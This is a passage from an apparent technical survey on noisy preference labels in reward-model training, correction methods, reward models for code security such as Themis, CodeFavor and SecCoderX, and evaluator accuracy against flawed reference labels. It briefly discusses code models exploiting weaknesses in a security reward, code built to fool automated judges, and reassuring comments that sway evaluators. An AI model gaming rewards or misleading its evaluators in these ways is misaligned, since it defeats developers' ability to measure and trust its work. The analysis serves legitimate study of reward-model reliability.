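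Under DPO, reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by one percentage point, while reversing 10% by length lowered it by more than eleven, to barely above chance. With 40% reversed by length, Dr.DPO did worse than chance. Cho and colleagues describe GAPO as the strongest method throughout, but at 40% it only ties with ordinary DPO.

DPO also scored lower with 10% of labels reversed by length than with 40%. More errors shouldn't help, so differences of two or three points in this table may be due to chance. The table doesn't separate the helpful and harmless halves of Anthropic's data, so it can't show whether safety labels are more vulnerable.

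The same researchers randomly reversed 20% of the labels in UltraFeedback, whose labels concern general quality, and trained the larger Mistral-7B-Instruct. They scored it with AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test that reports how often a model's answers win a comparison, adjusted for length. Before this training, the model won 17.1%. SimPO, another method that trains directly on pairs, raised that to 32.1% with the original labels but only to 25.1% with the reversed ones, so the errors removed almost half of the improvement. GAPO reached 35.7% with the original labels and 27.8% with the reversed ones. Dr.DPO reached 27.4% with the reversed labels, which is 0.4 points below GAPO, a smaller difference than the usual variation between repeated training runs.

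### Why another experiment found less damage

Losing almost half of the improvement is far worse than the 4% loss estimated earlier from the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues. In their experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, rather than human raters, scored 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and they treated its scores as the truth. They then trained much smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on up to 300,000 comparisons based on those scores. The scaling law still fitted well when they added noise.

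But their noise mostly reversed close pairs, where choosing the wrong answer does little harm, while the reversals in UltraFeedback were just as common among obvious pairs. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the two as separate noise models. In one, every pair has the same chance of reversal, and in the other, the chance depends on the true reward gap. The experiments also differ because the scaling law describes the improvement available when developers choose how far to optimize, while Cho and colleagues report the results of particular training recipes. Neither the 4% figure nor the near-half figure reliably predicts the result of another project.

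### Corrupting graded labels

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, studied labels that also record how much better an answer is. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, a public dataset of general preferences graded from −3 to +3. Their method learns six thresholds that divide the gap between two answers' rewards into seven zones, one for each grade. A large gap predicts a +3, a smaller one a +2, and so on.

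They corrupted the labels in two ways. One moved a label up or down by one grade, with equal probability. The other replaced it with one of the seven grades at random. They tested the results on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two collections of answers whose correct ranking is known.

| Training labels | RewardBench, overall | RewardBench, safety | RM-Bench, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.3% | 89.7% | 87.3% |
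| All moved by one grade | 84.6% | 85.3% | 87.8% |
| 25% replaced at random | 80.4% | 88.5% | 83.9% |
| 50% replaced at random | 75.7% | 87.8% | 82.6% |
| 75% replaced at random | 72.2% | 74.3% | 81.5% |
| All replaced at random | 53.2% | 48.0% | 39.8% |

Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-grade moves "systematic shift noise", but each move is equally likely to go up or down at random, so the errors are not systematic in the sense used here. A +1 can become a tie or a +2 but never a −1. The experiment shows that a reward model can tolerate inexact grades, but not that it can tolerate raters who keep choosing the insecure answer.

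Random replacement also changes fewer preferences than the replacement rate suggests. Only three of the seven grades favor the wrong answer, so replacing half of the labels reverses about 21% of the preferences and turns another 7% into ties. The paper reports that performance with 25% of labels replaced matches the original. This is true of the overall RM-Bench score, but RewardBench accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.4%. That drop could be chance, since RewardBench accuracy was 80.8% with three-quarters of the labels moved by one grade and 84.6% with all of them moved.

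Accuracy on safety pairs held up well until most of the labels were random, even though the training labels concerned general preference. This is possibly because many test pairs contrast an obviously safe answer with an obviously unsafe one. If so, the result is weak evidence about borderline answers. The experiment is even weaker evidence about code, because the model trained on the original labels ranked only 51.5% of RM-Bench's code pairs correctly, which is so close to chance that noise could hardly lower it.

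Grades may help even without added noise. The model with thresholds ranked 282 RewardBench pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The average reward gap on wrongly ranked pairs also fell, from 3.83 to 0.50, which Afsharrad and colleagues interpret as much less severe mistakes. But their method penalizes large thresholds, which keeps all its scores small. A fairer comparison would divide each model's gaps on wrongly ranked pairs by its typical gap.

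### Estimated error rates in real datasets

Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab to find labeling errors that had not been introduced deliberately. The program flags labels to which a model trained on the data assigns low probability.

| Dataset | Labels from | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
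| Anthropic's preference data | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

A flag means only that a label may be wrong. The figure for SHP, like the one for Anthropic's data, is probably too high because the analysis treated comparisons as scores for single answers.

Low figures can also be misleading. Cleanlab flags labels that break a pattern. If every rater misses the same kind of flaw, the wrong labels form the pattern, and a correct label from a security specialist would look improbable. The 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF therefore shows that its safety labels are consistent, but not that they are correct. They could be consistent partly because the annotators worked with an AI system.

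### Ten causes of diverging preferences

Raters often disagree without any of them making a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual votes behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5 in about 12,000 pairs. Raters in both datasets judged general quality, not safety. A pair counted as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

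The researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes in four classes. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
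| Style | Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or mistaken content | 14% | 24% |

In a safety example from MultiPref, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer says there are none, and the other lists some.

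Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference and that treating it as noise is a mistake. The table supports this for chat, as does the audit of Anthropic's data, where clear mistakes explained almost none of the disagreements. But the researchers assigned the causes themselves, so they could only identify errors they noticed. If two raters reject a program because of an injection flaw and two others like it because it is short, a researcher who misses the flaw would record a disagreement about length.

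### Can a reward model recognize a split vote?

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one on each pair's majority label and another on every individual label. They measured each model's confidence on new pairs, and the figures below give the average predicted chance that a rater would prefer the answer the model scored higher.

| Votes on the pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
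|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Mostly ties | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Diverging, with strong preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

In MultiPref, the reward models were about as confident when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Training on all the labels lowered confidence by a similar amount in both cases, so it didn't help to distinguish them. In HelpSteer2, confidence was only three or four points lower when raters disagreed.

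The rule that training reproduces the vote share applies to pairs that many raters have compared, so this result doesn't contradict it. Here the model had to predict from the text alone whether people would split over a pair it hadn't seen. The feature that divides people may also be the one that changes the score most. If most raters like long answers and some hate them, a model that has learned the majority's preference will score the long answer much higher.

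### Predicting a range of scores

If a reward model gives each answer a single score, the gap between two answers is zero both when raters consider them equal and when raters split evenly over which is better. Zhang and colleagues therefore had their model predict both the average score that raters would give an answer and the spread of those scores. The difference between two answers' scores then also has an average and a spread, which the model uses to predict votes. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one.

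If the average difference is zero and the standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no strong preferences. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, it predicts only 20% ties, with 23% of raters strongly preferring one answer and 23% strongly preferring the other. The second prediction might suit a pair of answers about whether 16-year-olds should vote.

The researchers trained such a model by matching its predicted votes to the recorded ones, with an allowance for raters who judge similar answers alike. This requires several labels per pair, at least in the training data. A simpler version for HelpSteer2 predicts how many raters will give an answer each score from 1 to 5, and treats the answer as divisive if it predicts many 1s and 5s.

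The test was to identify divisive pairs, meaning those with strongly diverging votes. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random non-divisive pair, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Average and spread | 0.615 | 0.582 |
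| Chances of scores 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 |

The new models give extra information and were about as accurate as the old ones at predicting which answer raters preferred. But even with the best result, 0.648, the model would put the wrong pair first more than a third of the time. That may be good enough to choose pairs for a second look, but not to decide automatically which labels to trust. A wide spread could also mean either that raters have different values or that only some of them noticed a flaw, and the spread alone can't distinguish the two. If nobody notices the flaw, the spread will be narrow.

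### How evaluators treat divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues found the same false decisiveness in a language model acting as a judge. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.1% of pairs where no annotator opposed the majority and in 73.8% of diverging pairs. They argue that an ideal judge would call a tie on more of the diverging pairs.

The judge also favored compliance over refusal in diverging pairs whose prompts came from the harmlessness half of Anthropic's data. When one answer complied and the other refused, it chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both answers refused, it tended to favor the one that suggested professional help or a solution over a plain statement that the model couldn't comply. For unclear requests, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while answers that asked what the user meant averaged 6.94.

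These biases matter for a company that has chosen a cautious policy, because its model will score lower in the evaluation for following that policy. Zhang and colleagues call this unfair, which seems right for disputed requests. But some complying answers will be harmless and some refusals needless, and the votes alone aren't enough to identify them.

They suggest finding divisive prompts and either removing them from general tests or studying them separately. To try this on WildBench, a test built from real user requests, they ranked its prompts by predicted divisiveness and read the top 50. In 21 of them, some answers complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge always preferred the complying answer. Another eight prompts were unclear. In six of those, one model asked for clarification, and it lost in five.

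### Corrections that assume one error rate

The simplest correction is label smoothing. Training normally sets the chosen answer's label to 1. With 20% smoothing, the label is 0.8, as if one rater in five would have chosen the other answer. The penalty is then lowest when the model predicts an 80% chance for the chosen answer, so training doesn't push the model to be more confident than that. This can stop it from memorizing individual mistakes. But smoothing treats every label as equally doubtful, and it shrinks the reward gaps further when random errors have already made them too small.

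A debiased loss tries to undo the shrinkage. Let L(chosen, rejected) be the usual penalty and L(rejected, chosen) the penalty if the label were reversed. If errors are random with a known rate e, training uses

debiased loss = ((1 − e) × L(chosen, rejected) − e × L(rejected, chosen)) / (1 − 2e)

To see why this works, write R for the penalty under the right label and W for the penalty under the wrong one. A share 1 − e of the labels are right and contribute ((1 − e)R − eW)/(1 − 2e) each. The other labels are wrong and contribute ((1 − e)W − eR)/(1 − 2e). In the weighted average, the W terms cancel and the R terms add up to

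((1 − e)² − e²) × R / (1 − 2e) = R

On average, the model therefore trains as if all the labels were right.

The method depends heavily on a good estimate of e. In the earlier example, 90% of careful raters preferred the parameterized query, but 20% random errors reduced its share of the labels to 74%. The debiased loss recovers (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 90%. If the company estimated e at 30%, it would get (0.74 − 0.3)/0.4 = 110%, which is impossible, and training would keep pushing the scores apart. This can happen even with the right e when each pair has only one label, because the subtracted penalty lets the loss fall without limit as the gap between the scores widens. Developers need to stop training early or restrain the scores in some other way.

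### Why these corrections can't repair a missed flaw

Systematic errors, by contrast, can give the insecure answer most of the votes. In the earlier example, where only 20% of raters notice the injection flaw, the parameterized query gets 43% of the votes. The table shows the results of the same corrections for both examples, along with another common method, which keeps a pair only if three independent raters all agree.

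| Treatment | Learned gap, 20% random errors | Learned gap, most raters miss the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 2.20 | 2.94 |
| No correction | 1.05 | −0.28 |
| Label smoothing at 20% | 0.59 | −0.17 |
| Debiased loss with e = 20% | 2.20 | −0.48 |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | 3.14 | −0.85 |

None of the treatments corrects the wrong order in the last column, and two of them make it worse. The debiased loss divides the distance between the vote share and one half by 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate. For any error rate below 50%, this moves the share further from one half in the direction it already leans. An error rate above 50% would put the parameterized query ahead, but it would also reverse every pair that the raters had labeled correctly. To use a separate rate for programs with hidden flaws, the company would have to know which programs those were, in which case it could correct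 their labels instead.

### Filtering by agreement

Requiring unanimity multiplies the learned gap by three, because three independent raters must all make the same choice. This helps if most raters are right about the pair. If most are wrong, the filter discards many of the votes that could have exposed the error and keeps the unanimous mistakes, as it would with the `os.popen` pair.

Filtering is nevertheless ordinary practice. HelpSteer2's original release left out the pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to obtain them separately.

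For safety labels, the bigger danger is losing the hard cases. People rarely disagree about a recipe for a bomb, but they do disagree about advice on disciplining a pet or a video game about overthrowing the government. In WildBench, 42% of the 50 prompts that looked most divisive involved a choice between complying and refusing, so filtering out disputed prompts would have removed many of the requests that test when a model refuses. Filtering by reward-model agreement could have a similar effect. In the audit of Anthropic's data, it would have removed nearly twice as large a share of the harmlessness pairs as of the helpfulness pairs.

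If a company removed disputed pairs, its reward model would train on few borderline answers but still have to score them during reinforcement learning. Testing on a set filtered the same way would not reveal the problem, since the borderline pairs would be missing there too. The company could instead keep disputed safety pairs and send them to someone who can apply the written policy, or train on the full distribution of votes if the dispute is about values.

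### Reweighting suspicious labels

Reweighting keeps every pair but gives some less influence. To set the weights, GAPO makes a small, temporary change to the model's parameters for each batch of pairs, in the direction that most weakens the average preference for the chosen answers. It then measures how much the preference weakens for each pair and gives the smallest weights to the pairs where it weakens most, on the assumption that preferences are more fragile when the label is wrong. The extra calculations roughly double the time for each training step.

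Cho and colleagues checked this assumption by randomly reversing 20% of the labels. After one pass through the data, the reversed pairs had weights 16.9% smaller on average than the others. Among the fifth of pairs with the smallest weights, 30.1% were reversed, compared with 16.9% among the fifth with the largest. GAPO therefore tends to give reversed pairs less weight, but about 70% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth are correct, and Cho and colleagues warn against using the weights to detect errors.

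Zhu and colleagues weight individual tokens (words and word fragments) because a rejected answer may be mostly right. This could suit code, where the secure and insecure versions may differ in only one line. In their analysis, a token should get less weight the more likely its pair is to be mislabeled and the more the token affects training. Since nobody knows how likely each label is to be wrong, the method treats it as a sign of a wrong label when the model gives the rejected token an unusually high probability compared with the chosen one. If the model has learned to paste usernames into queries, the method could therefore mistake a correct label for a wrong one when the chosen answer uses a placeholder instead.

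### A comparison on safety labels

Pan and colleagues compared more than a dozen correction methods on the severity ratings in PKU-SafeRLHF, which are all safety labels. They reduced the ratings to two levels and reversed some of the training labels, but left the test labels unchanged. None of the other experiments described above trained only on safety labels, and none used security labels.

Their own method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the reward model's predictions for answers of similar meaning. It then leaves out a fixed share of the labels, those that fit worst, and trains on the rest. It worked best when that share was close to the share of wrong labels. The researchers knew how many labels were wrong because they had planted the errors, but an ordinary company would have to guess.

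With no correction, the reward model explained 64% of the variation in the test labels. An early method that estimates error rates and adjusts the loss raised this to 67%, the best existing method to 75%, and SelectiveRM to 77%. The benefit was smaller after reinforcement learning. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, SelectiveRM raised the safety score from 0.727 without correction to 0.745 for a model based on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.953 to 0.965 for one based on LLaMA2-7B. The gains were larger on another test, FFT, where the score rose from 0.217 to 0.268 for Qwen and from 0.784 to 0.820 for LLaMA. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged the answers. Pan and colleagues give no results for training on the unreversed labels, so it is unclear how much of the harm from the reversed labels the corrections undid.

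SelectiveRM relies on correct labels being more consistent with the labels on similar answers than wrong ones are. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail when errors imitate a genuine pattern, though they expect such errors mainly from an adversary. Ordinary raters could also make them unintentionally. If raters label hundreds of programs with the same subtle injection flaw as secure, and a specialist correctly rejects three, those three labels will be the least consistent with the rest, and the method may well exclude them.

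## What reward models have learned about code security

Researchers can test whether a reward model favors secure code by checking whether it scores the repaired version of a vulnerable program above the original. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) ran this test on dozens of reward models with 991 pairs of programs in eight languages. It also tested functional correctness (whether the code does its job), speed, memory use and readability, with about 8,900 pairs in all.

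### Where the security pairs came from

Most of the security pairs came from GitHub commits, which are recorded changes to a project. A commit that fixes a vulnerability provides a pair made up of the code before the fix and the code after it. Paul and colleagues searched openly licensed projects for such commits in four steps.

- They searched for single-file changes using terms such as "sql injection" and "hardcoded password", and trained a classifier on the results to find more.
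- They kept changes that a project had merged and not reversed, and ignored projects with few contributors or users.
- Several language models checked whether each change improved security and had no other purpose.
- A language model then wrote a request that either version of the program could plausibly answer.

The later version counts as the secure one. This procedure produced 769 of the 991 pairs. Another 173 came from the 207 pairs that developers had judged for Liu and colleagues, and the other 49 came from three smaller collections.

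### Accuracy on security and correctness

The table shows how often some of the models scored the better program higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Reward model | Correctness | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 78.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3% | 75.0% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4% | 73.3% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 49.6% |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 94.6% |
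| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77.0% | 87.7% |

Paul and colleagues trained the last two models. They call the existing models largely unusable for qualities such as security and efficiency, and say that many score at random. That description fits AceCodeRM-32B well but understates the accuracy of Athene-RM-70B, which judged almost four in five security pairs correctly.

A few models scored far below 50%, including one at 14.5% on security. Paul and colleagues blame the low resolution of the scores, which these models write as text. If two programs both get a 4 out of 5, the model hasn't picked the secure one. The low results therefore probably don't mean that these models prefer insecure code.

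### Why the gap doesn't prove that human labels are to blame

Several results suggest that the gap between correctness and security in these reward models has causes other than noisy human labels. Label noise could still contribute, since the developers missed most of the security differences, and reward models trained on labels from people like them would learn little about security. But the gap does not prove that this happened.

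AceCodeRM and CodeScaler were trained on preference labels derived from running programs, so raters' views of security did not affect the labels. The models still scored 24 and 14 percentage points lower on security than on correctness, respectively. A model can do badly on security just because it wasn't trained on it.

An experiment by Paul and colleagues supports this explanation. After a first stage of training on general preferences, they trained an 8-billion-parameter version of their model on correctness pairs alone. The model scored 90.3% on correctness and 75.6% on security, a gap as large as that of most models in the table. When trained on pairs for all five qualities, the same model scored 91.8% on correctness and 93.3% on security.

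Whether a model judges security better or worse than correctness also depends on the test. On the pairs from Liu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-405B, acting as a judge, chose the secure program 99.0% of the time but the correct one only 68.9%. The security pairs contained patterns that static analyzers recognize, while many of the incorrect programs had subtle bugs.

Researchers could measure the effect of human errors by having ordinary developers and security specialists label the same pairs. They could then train one reward model on each set of labels and compare the two models on flaws confirmed by an attack.

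### How much similar training pairs helped

Themis-RM did well on security partly because its training data resembled the test data. The training set has more than 350,000 pairs covering all five qualities, and 126,586 of them came from GitHub commits found by the same procedure as the test pairs.

Themis-RM probably didn't succeed by memorizing the test pairs. The training commits date from before March 2019 and the test commits from June 2019 or later, and the two sets come from different projects. Paul and colleagues also removed training examples whose requests shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a test request.

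But new pairs can still resemble the old ones, because the same search terms, classifier and checks selected both sets and so favored the same types of flaw. The language models that checked the commits would also have tended to reject real repairs if they couldn't see why they mattered. The remaining flaws are ones that language models recognize easily, which may help explain why even the smallest Themis-RM reached 87.7% on security, well above its 77.0% on correctness.

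If Themis-RM-32B relies on a shortcut, it is probably one specific to security commits, rather than the cruder one of learning what code looks like after any commit. A version trained only on readability pairs, which included commits found in the same way, scored just 67.7% on security. However, that version was also weak on readability, at 71.1%, so it may not have learned much.

The overall score limits how much the similarity can have mattered. Themis-RM-32B scored 94.6%, which means it ranked about 54 of the 991 pairs wrongly. Even if all 54 were among the 222 pairs that didn't come from this procedure, it would have ranked 76% of those correctly, and the true figure could be much higher.

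However, most of those 222 pairs aren't very different from the training data either. A language model wrote the fixes in the 173 pairs from Liu and colleagues, and Themis-RM had trained on more than 37,000 artificially generated vulnerability fixes. The 49 pairs from other collections are too few to settle the question. A company choosing a reward model should check the accuracy for each source of pairs, which Paul and colleagues also publish, before relying on the average.

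### Naming the criterion

Themis-RM can take an instruction that names the quality to judge. The security instruction mentions input validation, output encoding, error handling and secure coding practices. During training, the instruction named a single quality in 65% of examples, all the qualities in 20%, and none in 15%.

The instruction made only a small difference. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.3% on security when the instruction named security and 91.4% when it listed every quality. A version trained without such instructions scored 91.9%.

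The effect was much larger in CodeFavor, Liu and colleagues' method for training small models to compare code. Leaving the criterion blank lowered security accuracy by 13 to 18 percentage points, but the larger model's accuracy on correctness rose slightly, from 63.0% to 64.8%.

The difference may be partly due to training. Every CodeFavor training example stated a criterion, so a blank one was unlike anything in its training data, whereas this version of Themis-RM was trained without instructions.

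Another reason may be that the Themis pairs contain few conflicts between qualities. The language models that checked the commits could give the top two grades only to changes that introduced no new problems. If the repaired program is as good as the original in every other way, "Which is better?" and "Which is more secure?" have the same answer. The answers may differ in the shop example, because the insecure function is shorter. A test of whether naming the criterion helps should include many pairs in which the more secure program is worse in some other way.

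### Learning from a stronger model's judgments

CodeFavor takes a request, two programs and a criterion as input, and picks the program that better meets the criterion. An ordinary reward model scores each program separately. CodeFavor's training labels came from two sources.

- Llama-3-70B read 22,469 Python commits, explained each change and decided whether it clearly improved the code. If so, it rewrote the change as a preference pair. This produced 20,641 pairs.
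- The smaller Llama-3-8B answered about 50,000 programming requests, and Llama-3-70B reviewed its answers. When it saw a significant weakness, it wrote an improved version, which became the preferred program. This produced 41,595 pairs.

Liu and colleagues trained four small models on each set and averaged the weights of each model's two versions. The table shows results for the versions that answer with a single letter.

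| Model | Security, before | Security, after | Correctness, before | Correctness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 82.9% | 96.6% | 51.4% | 58.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 92.3% | 52.4% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.3% | 95.2% | 49.5% | 58.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.5% | 95.7% | 48.5% | 62.4% |

Much of Gemma-2-9B's large improvement may have come from having to choose an answer in every pair, and less of it from learning about vulnerabilities. The scores count undecided answers as half right. Before training, the model gave no clear choice on about 95% of the security pairs and chose correctly on the rest. After training, it had to choose every time and was wrong on 7.7%.

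The strength of the reviewing model also mattered. Mistral Nemo reached 95.7% on security when the 70B model reviewed the 8B model's code, but only 87.0% when the 8B model reviewed its own code and 89.4% when the 70B model did both jobs. Correctness stayed between 58.9% and 60.7%. Liu and colleagues point to models' bias toward their own output, since a model reviewing its own code accepted more of the first attempts. A model that misses a flaw while writing a program may well miss it again while reviewing, which would make the label error systematic.

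Model-written comments can also mislead. When Liu and colleagues left the comments in the code during training and testing, Mistral-7B's security accuracy fell from 91.8% to 79.2%, though Mistral Nemo's hardly changed. The researchers suspect that reassuring comments make faulty code look better.

### Training a code model with a vulnerability detector

High accuracy on pairs doesn't show that a reward model can train another model to write secure code. Paul and colleagues tested their models on pairs containing code designed to fool automated judges, but the pairs differed in correctness, not security. Themis-RM-32B was 81% to 83% accurate on them, compared with 94.3% on ordinary correctness pairs. Accuracy on security could drop similarly when a code model learns to exploit weaknesses in a security reward.

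*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* uses a reward model to train code models, in a system called SecCoderX. The reward model's labels come from collections of vulnerable and repaired code, most of it from real security commits. For some of the labeled programs, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write out the reasoning that leads to each verdict. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate this reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward verdicts that matched the labels.

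The reward model also receives the name of the weakness to look for. This raised its F1 score from 64.0 to 67.9. F1 combines the share of vulnerable programs the model flags with the share of its flags that are right. But a program could avoid the named weakness, contain a different one and still get the full security reward.

On average across four tests, the finished reward model flagged 81% of the vulnerable programs, and 59% of its flags were correct. Its F1 was 67.9, slightly better than GPT-4.1's 66.3. Both scores may be unimpressive, because flagging every program would give an F1 of 66.7 if half the test programs were vulnerable.

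On PrimeVul, the hardest of the four tests, the reward model flagged 81% of the vulnerable programs, but only 50.3% of its flags were correct. If half the programs were vulnerable, it must have flagged about 80% of the secure ones too, so its flags would be almost useless for telling the two apart. Under the same assumption, it flagged 71% of vulnerable programs and 27% of secure ones on another test, R2Vul, which makes its flags much more useful there.

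### What SecCoderX rewards

A code model could earn a good security score by writing nothing, since an empty program has no vulnerabilities. SecCoderX therefore compares each new answer with the one the original model gave before training. The reward is

reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

The format score is 1 if the code is in a properly marked block. Security is 2 if the reward model finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. Length is 1 if the answer is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 beyond those limits. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the structure of the new code matches that of the original.

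If the original model wrote the three-line injectable function from the shop example and the reward model judged every answer correctly, the rewards would be as follows.

| New answer | Security | Length | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same injectable function | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The same three lines, with a placeholder for the username | 2 | 1 | 6 to 8 |
| The eleven-line parameterized function | 2 | −2 | −7 to −3 |
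| An empty answer | 2 | −2 | −3 |

The formula rewards the smallest possible repair and penalizes an empty answer. It also scores the longer parameterized function below the injectable one, although both work and only the longer one is secure. This matters mainly for very short code, because most repairs to longer programs would stay within the length limits. The formula uses an answer's similarity to the original as a proxy for how well the program works, without testing it.

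### Did the code still work?

The researchers trained three code models and tested them on two security benchmarks. The table gives averages over both. Software tests determine the functionality score on one benchmark, and Gemini-2.5-Flash, another language model, assigns it on the other. The combined score equals the functionality score if the answer is secure and zero if it isn't.

| Code model | Secure answers, before and after | Functionality, before and after | Combined, before and after |
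|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 44.0%, 49.0% | 39.4%, 41.8% | 20.0%, 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 47.6%, 55.4% | 52.4%, 51.0% | 28.4%, 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.6%, 54.0% | 57.3%, 56.3% | 32.5%, 35.8% |

The researchers report a relative improvement of about 10% in the combined score, which is a gain of 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points. Even the best model still gave insecure answers nearly half the time. Functionality fell slightly for the two Qwen models, but all three models did better on the first attempt at general programming tests.

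Two earlier training methods, ProSec and SafeCoder, did worse. ProSec cut the functionality of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 57.3% to 37.2%, and SafeCoder cut it to 40.4%. Their combined scores fell to about 20%. SecCoderX shows that security training doesn't have to reduce functionality that much.

A reward model with so many false alarms can still help if it flags vulnerable programs more often than secure ones, because secure programs then receive higher rewards on average. When the researchers removed the security reward, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's share of secure answers fell by 6.0 points, almost all of the 6.5 it had gained. Removing the similarity term raised security by 2.0 points and lowered functionality by 5.6, but the combined score still rose by 0.5. The full formula therefore isn't the best by the researchers' own measure, although such a small difference could be due to chance.

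The SecCoderX reward model gives one verdict on a whole program. A process reward model, such as SecCodePRM from 2026, scores the code step by step. For the injectable function, it could give a low score only to the line that pastes the username into the query. This would be especially useful in a long program, where a single verdict doesn't show which line to change. But it requires labels for individual steps, and some flaws have no obvious step to label, such as a missing check on whether a user may see an order.

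### Four substitutes for human security labels

The projects in this section avoid paying people to label each program, but their labels have errors of their own.

| Source of the label | What counts as secure | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|
| Repository fixes | The code after a security commit | The new version may have other flaws, and unrelated edits may count as repairs |
| Static analyzers | Code that draws no warning | Harmless patterns draw warnings, and flaws outside the rules pass |
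| Model judgments | The version a language model prefers | The model may miss a flaw or be swayed by presentation |
| Security tests | Code that survives the attacks tried | Flaws that no test triggers pass, and so may code that doesn't work |

An advantage of repository fixes is that programmers wrote both versions for a real project. This source was supposed to avoid human blind spots, but it keeps some of them because somebody has to notice a flaw before it can be fixed. If developers consistently overlook a certain kind of permission error, few commits will repair it, and many programs with that error will appear on the secure side of a pair.

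A label's reliability also depends on whether it is relative or absolute. A commit that repairs an SQL injection is good evidence that the new version is better than the old one, which is all Themis-RM needs. It is weaker evidence that the new version is secure, because another flaw may remain. SecCoderX needs a yes/no label, so it is more exposed to this error. Naming the weakness reduces the problem, because the label then has to be right only about SQL injection.

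Static analyzers give the same verdict every time, but SecCoderX found them slower and less accurate than its reward model on comparable hardware. Many analyzers also need code that compiles, while a model's answer is often a single function. Paul and colleagues add that analyzers can't catch vulnerabilities that depend on other components or on how the program runs.

Model judgments are much easier to scale, but the CodeFavor results show how much they depend on the model used. Security tests give the strongest evidence that a flaw is real, because a successful attack is hard to dispute. They are also the hardest to collect because someone must get the program running and write the attack. In the Themis benchmark, only eight of the 991 security pairs come from the collection whose repairs both people and software tests had confirmed.

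A company can combine these sources, but it should test its reward model on labels from a source it didn't use in training, so that the test doesn't share the training labels' errors. For example, a company that trained on repository fixes could test the model against the results of attacks on a few hundred programs. This could reveal flaws that both the model and the original developers missed.

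## Safety classifiers and automated judges built on disputed labels

An evaluator's published accuracy is how often it matches the reference labels, some of which are wrong. Random label errors make a good evaluator look worse than it is, while errors it shares with the labels can make it look better.

### What wrong reference labels do to a score

Suppose an evaluator labels programs secure or insecure and is right with probability a. The reference labels are wrong with probability e, independently of the evaluator's mistakes. The two labels match when both are right or both are wrong, so

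measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

An evaluator that is right 90% of the time scores 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74% against labels with 20% errors, and a perfect one would score 80%. A company that knows the label error rate can calculate the evaluator's true accuracy from its score, but it needs about six times as many test programs to estimate it as precisely as with perfect labels.

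Random labeling errors distort metrics for a rare label more than they distort overall accuracy. Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers are unsafe and 5% of the reference labels are wrong. The reference then marks 86 answers as unsafe, 38 of them correctly and 48 wrongly. A perfect evaluator flags the 40 unsafe answers and scores 95% accuracy against this reference, but it appears to catch only 38 of 86 unsafe answers, or 44%.

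If the evaluator and the reference labels tend to be wrong about the same programs, the formula needs another term. With w as the share of programs on which both are wrong,

measured accuracy = a − e + 2w

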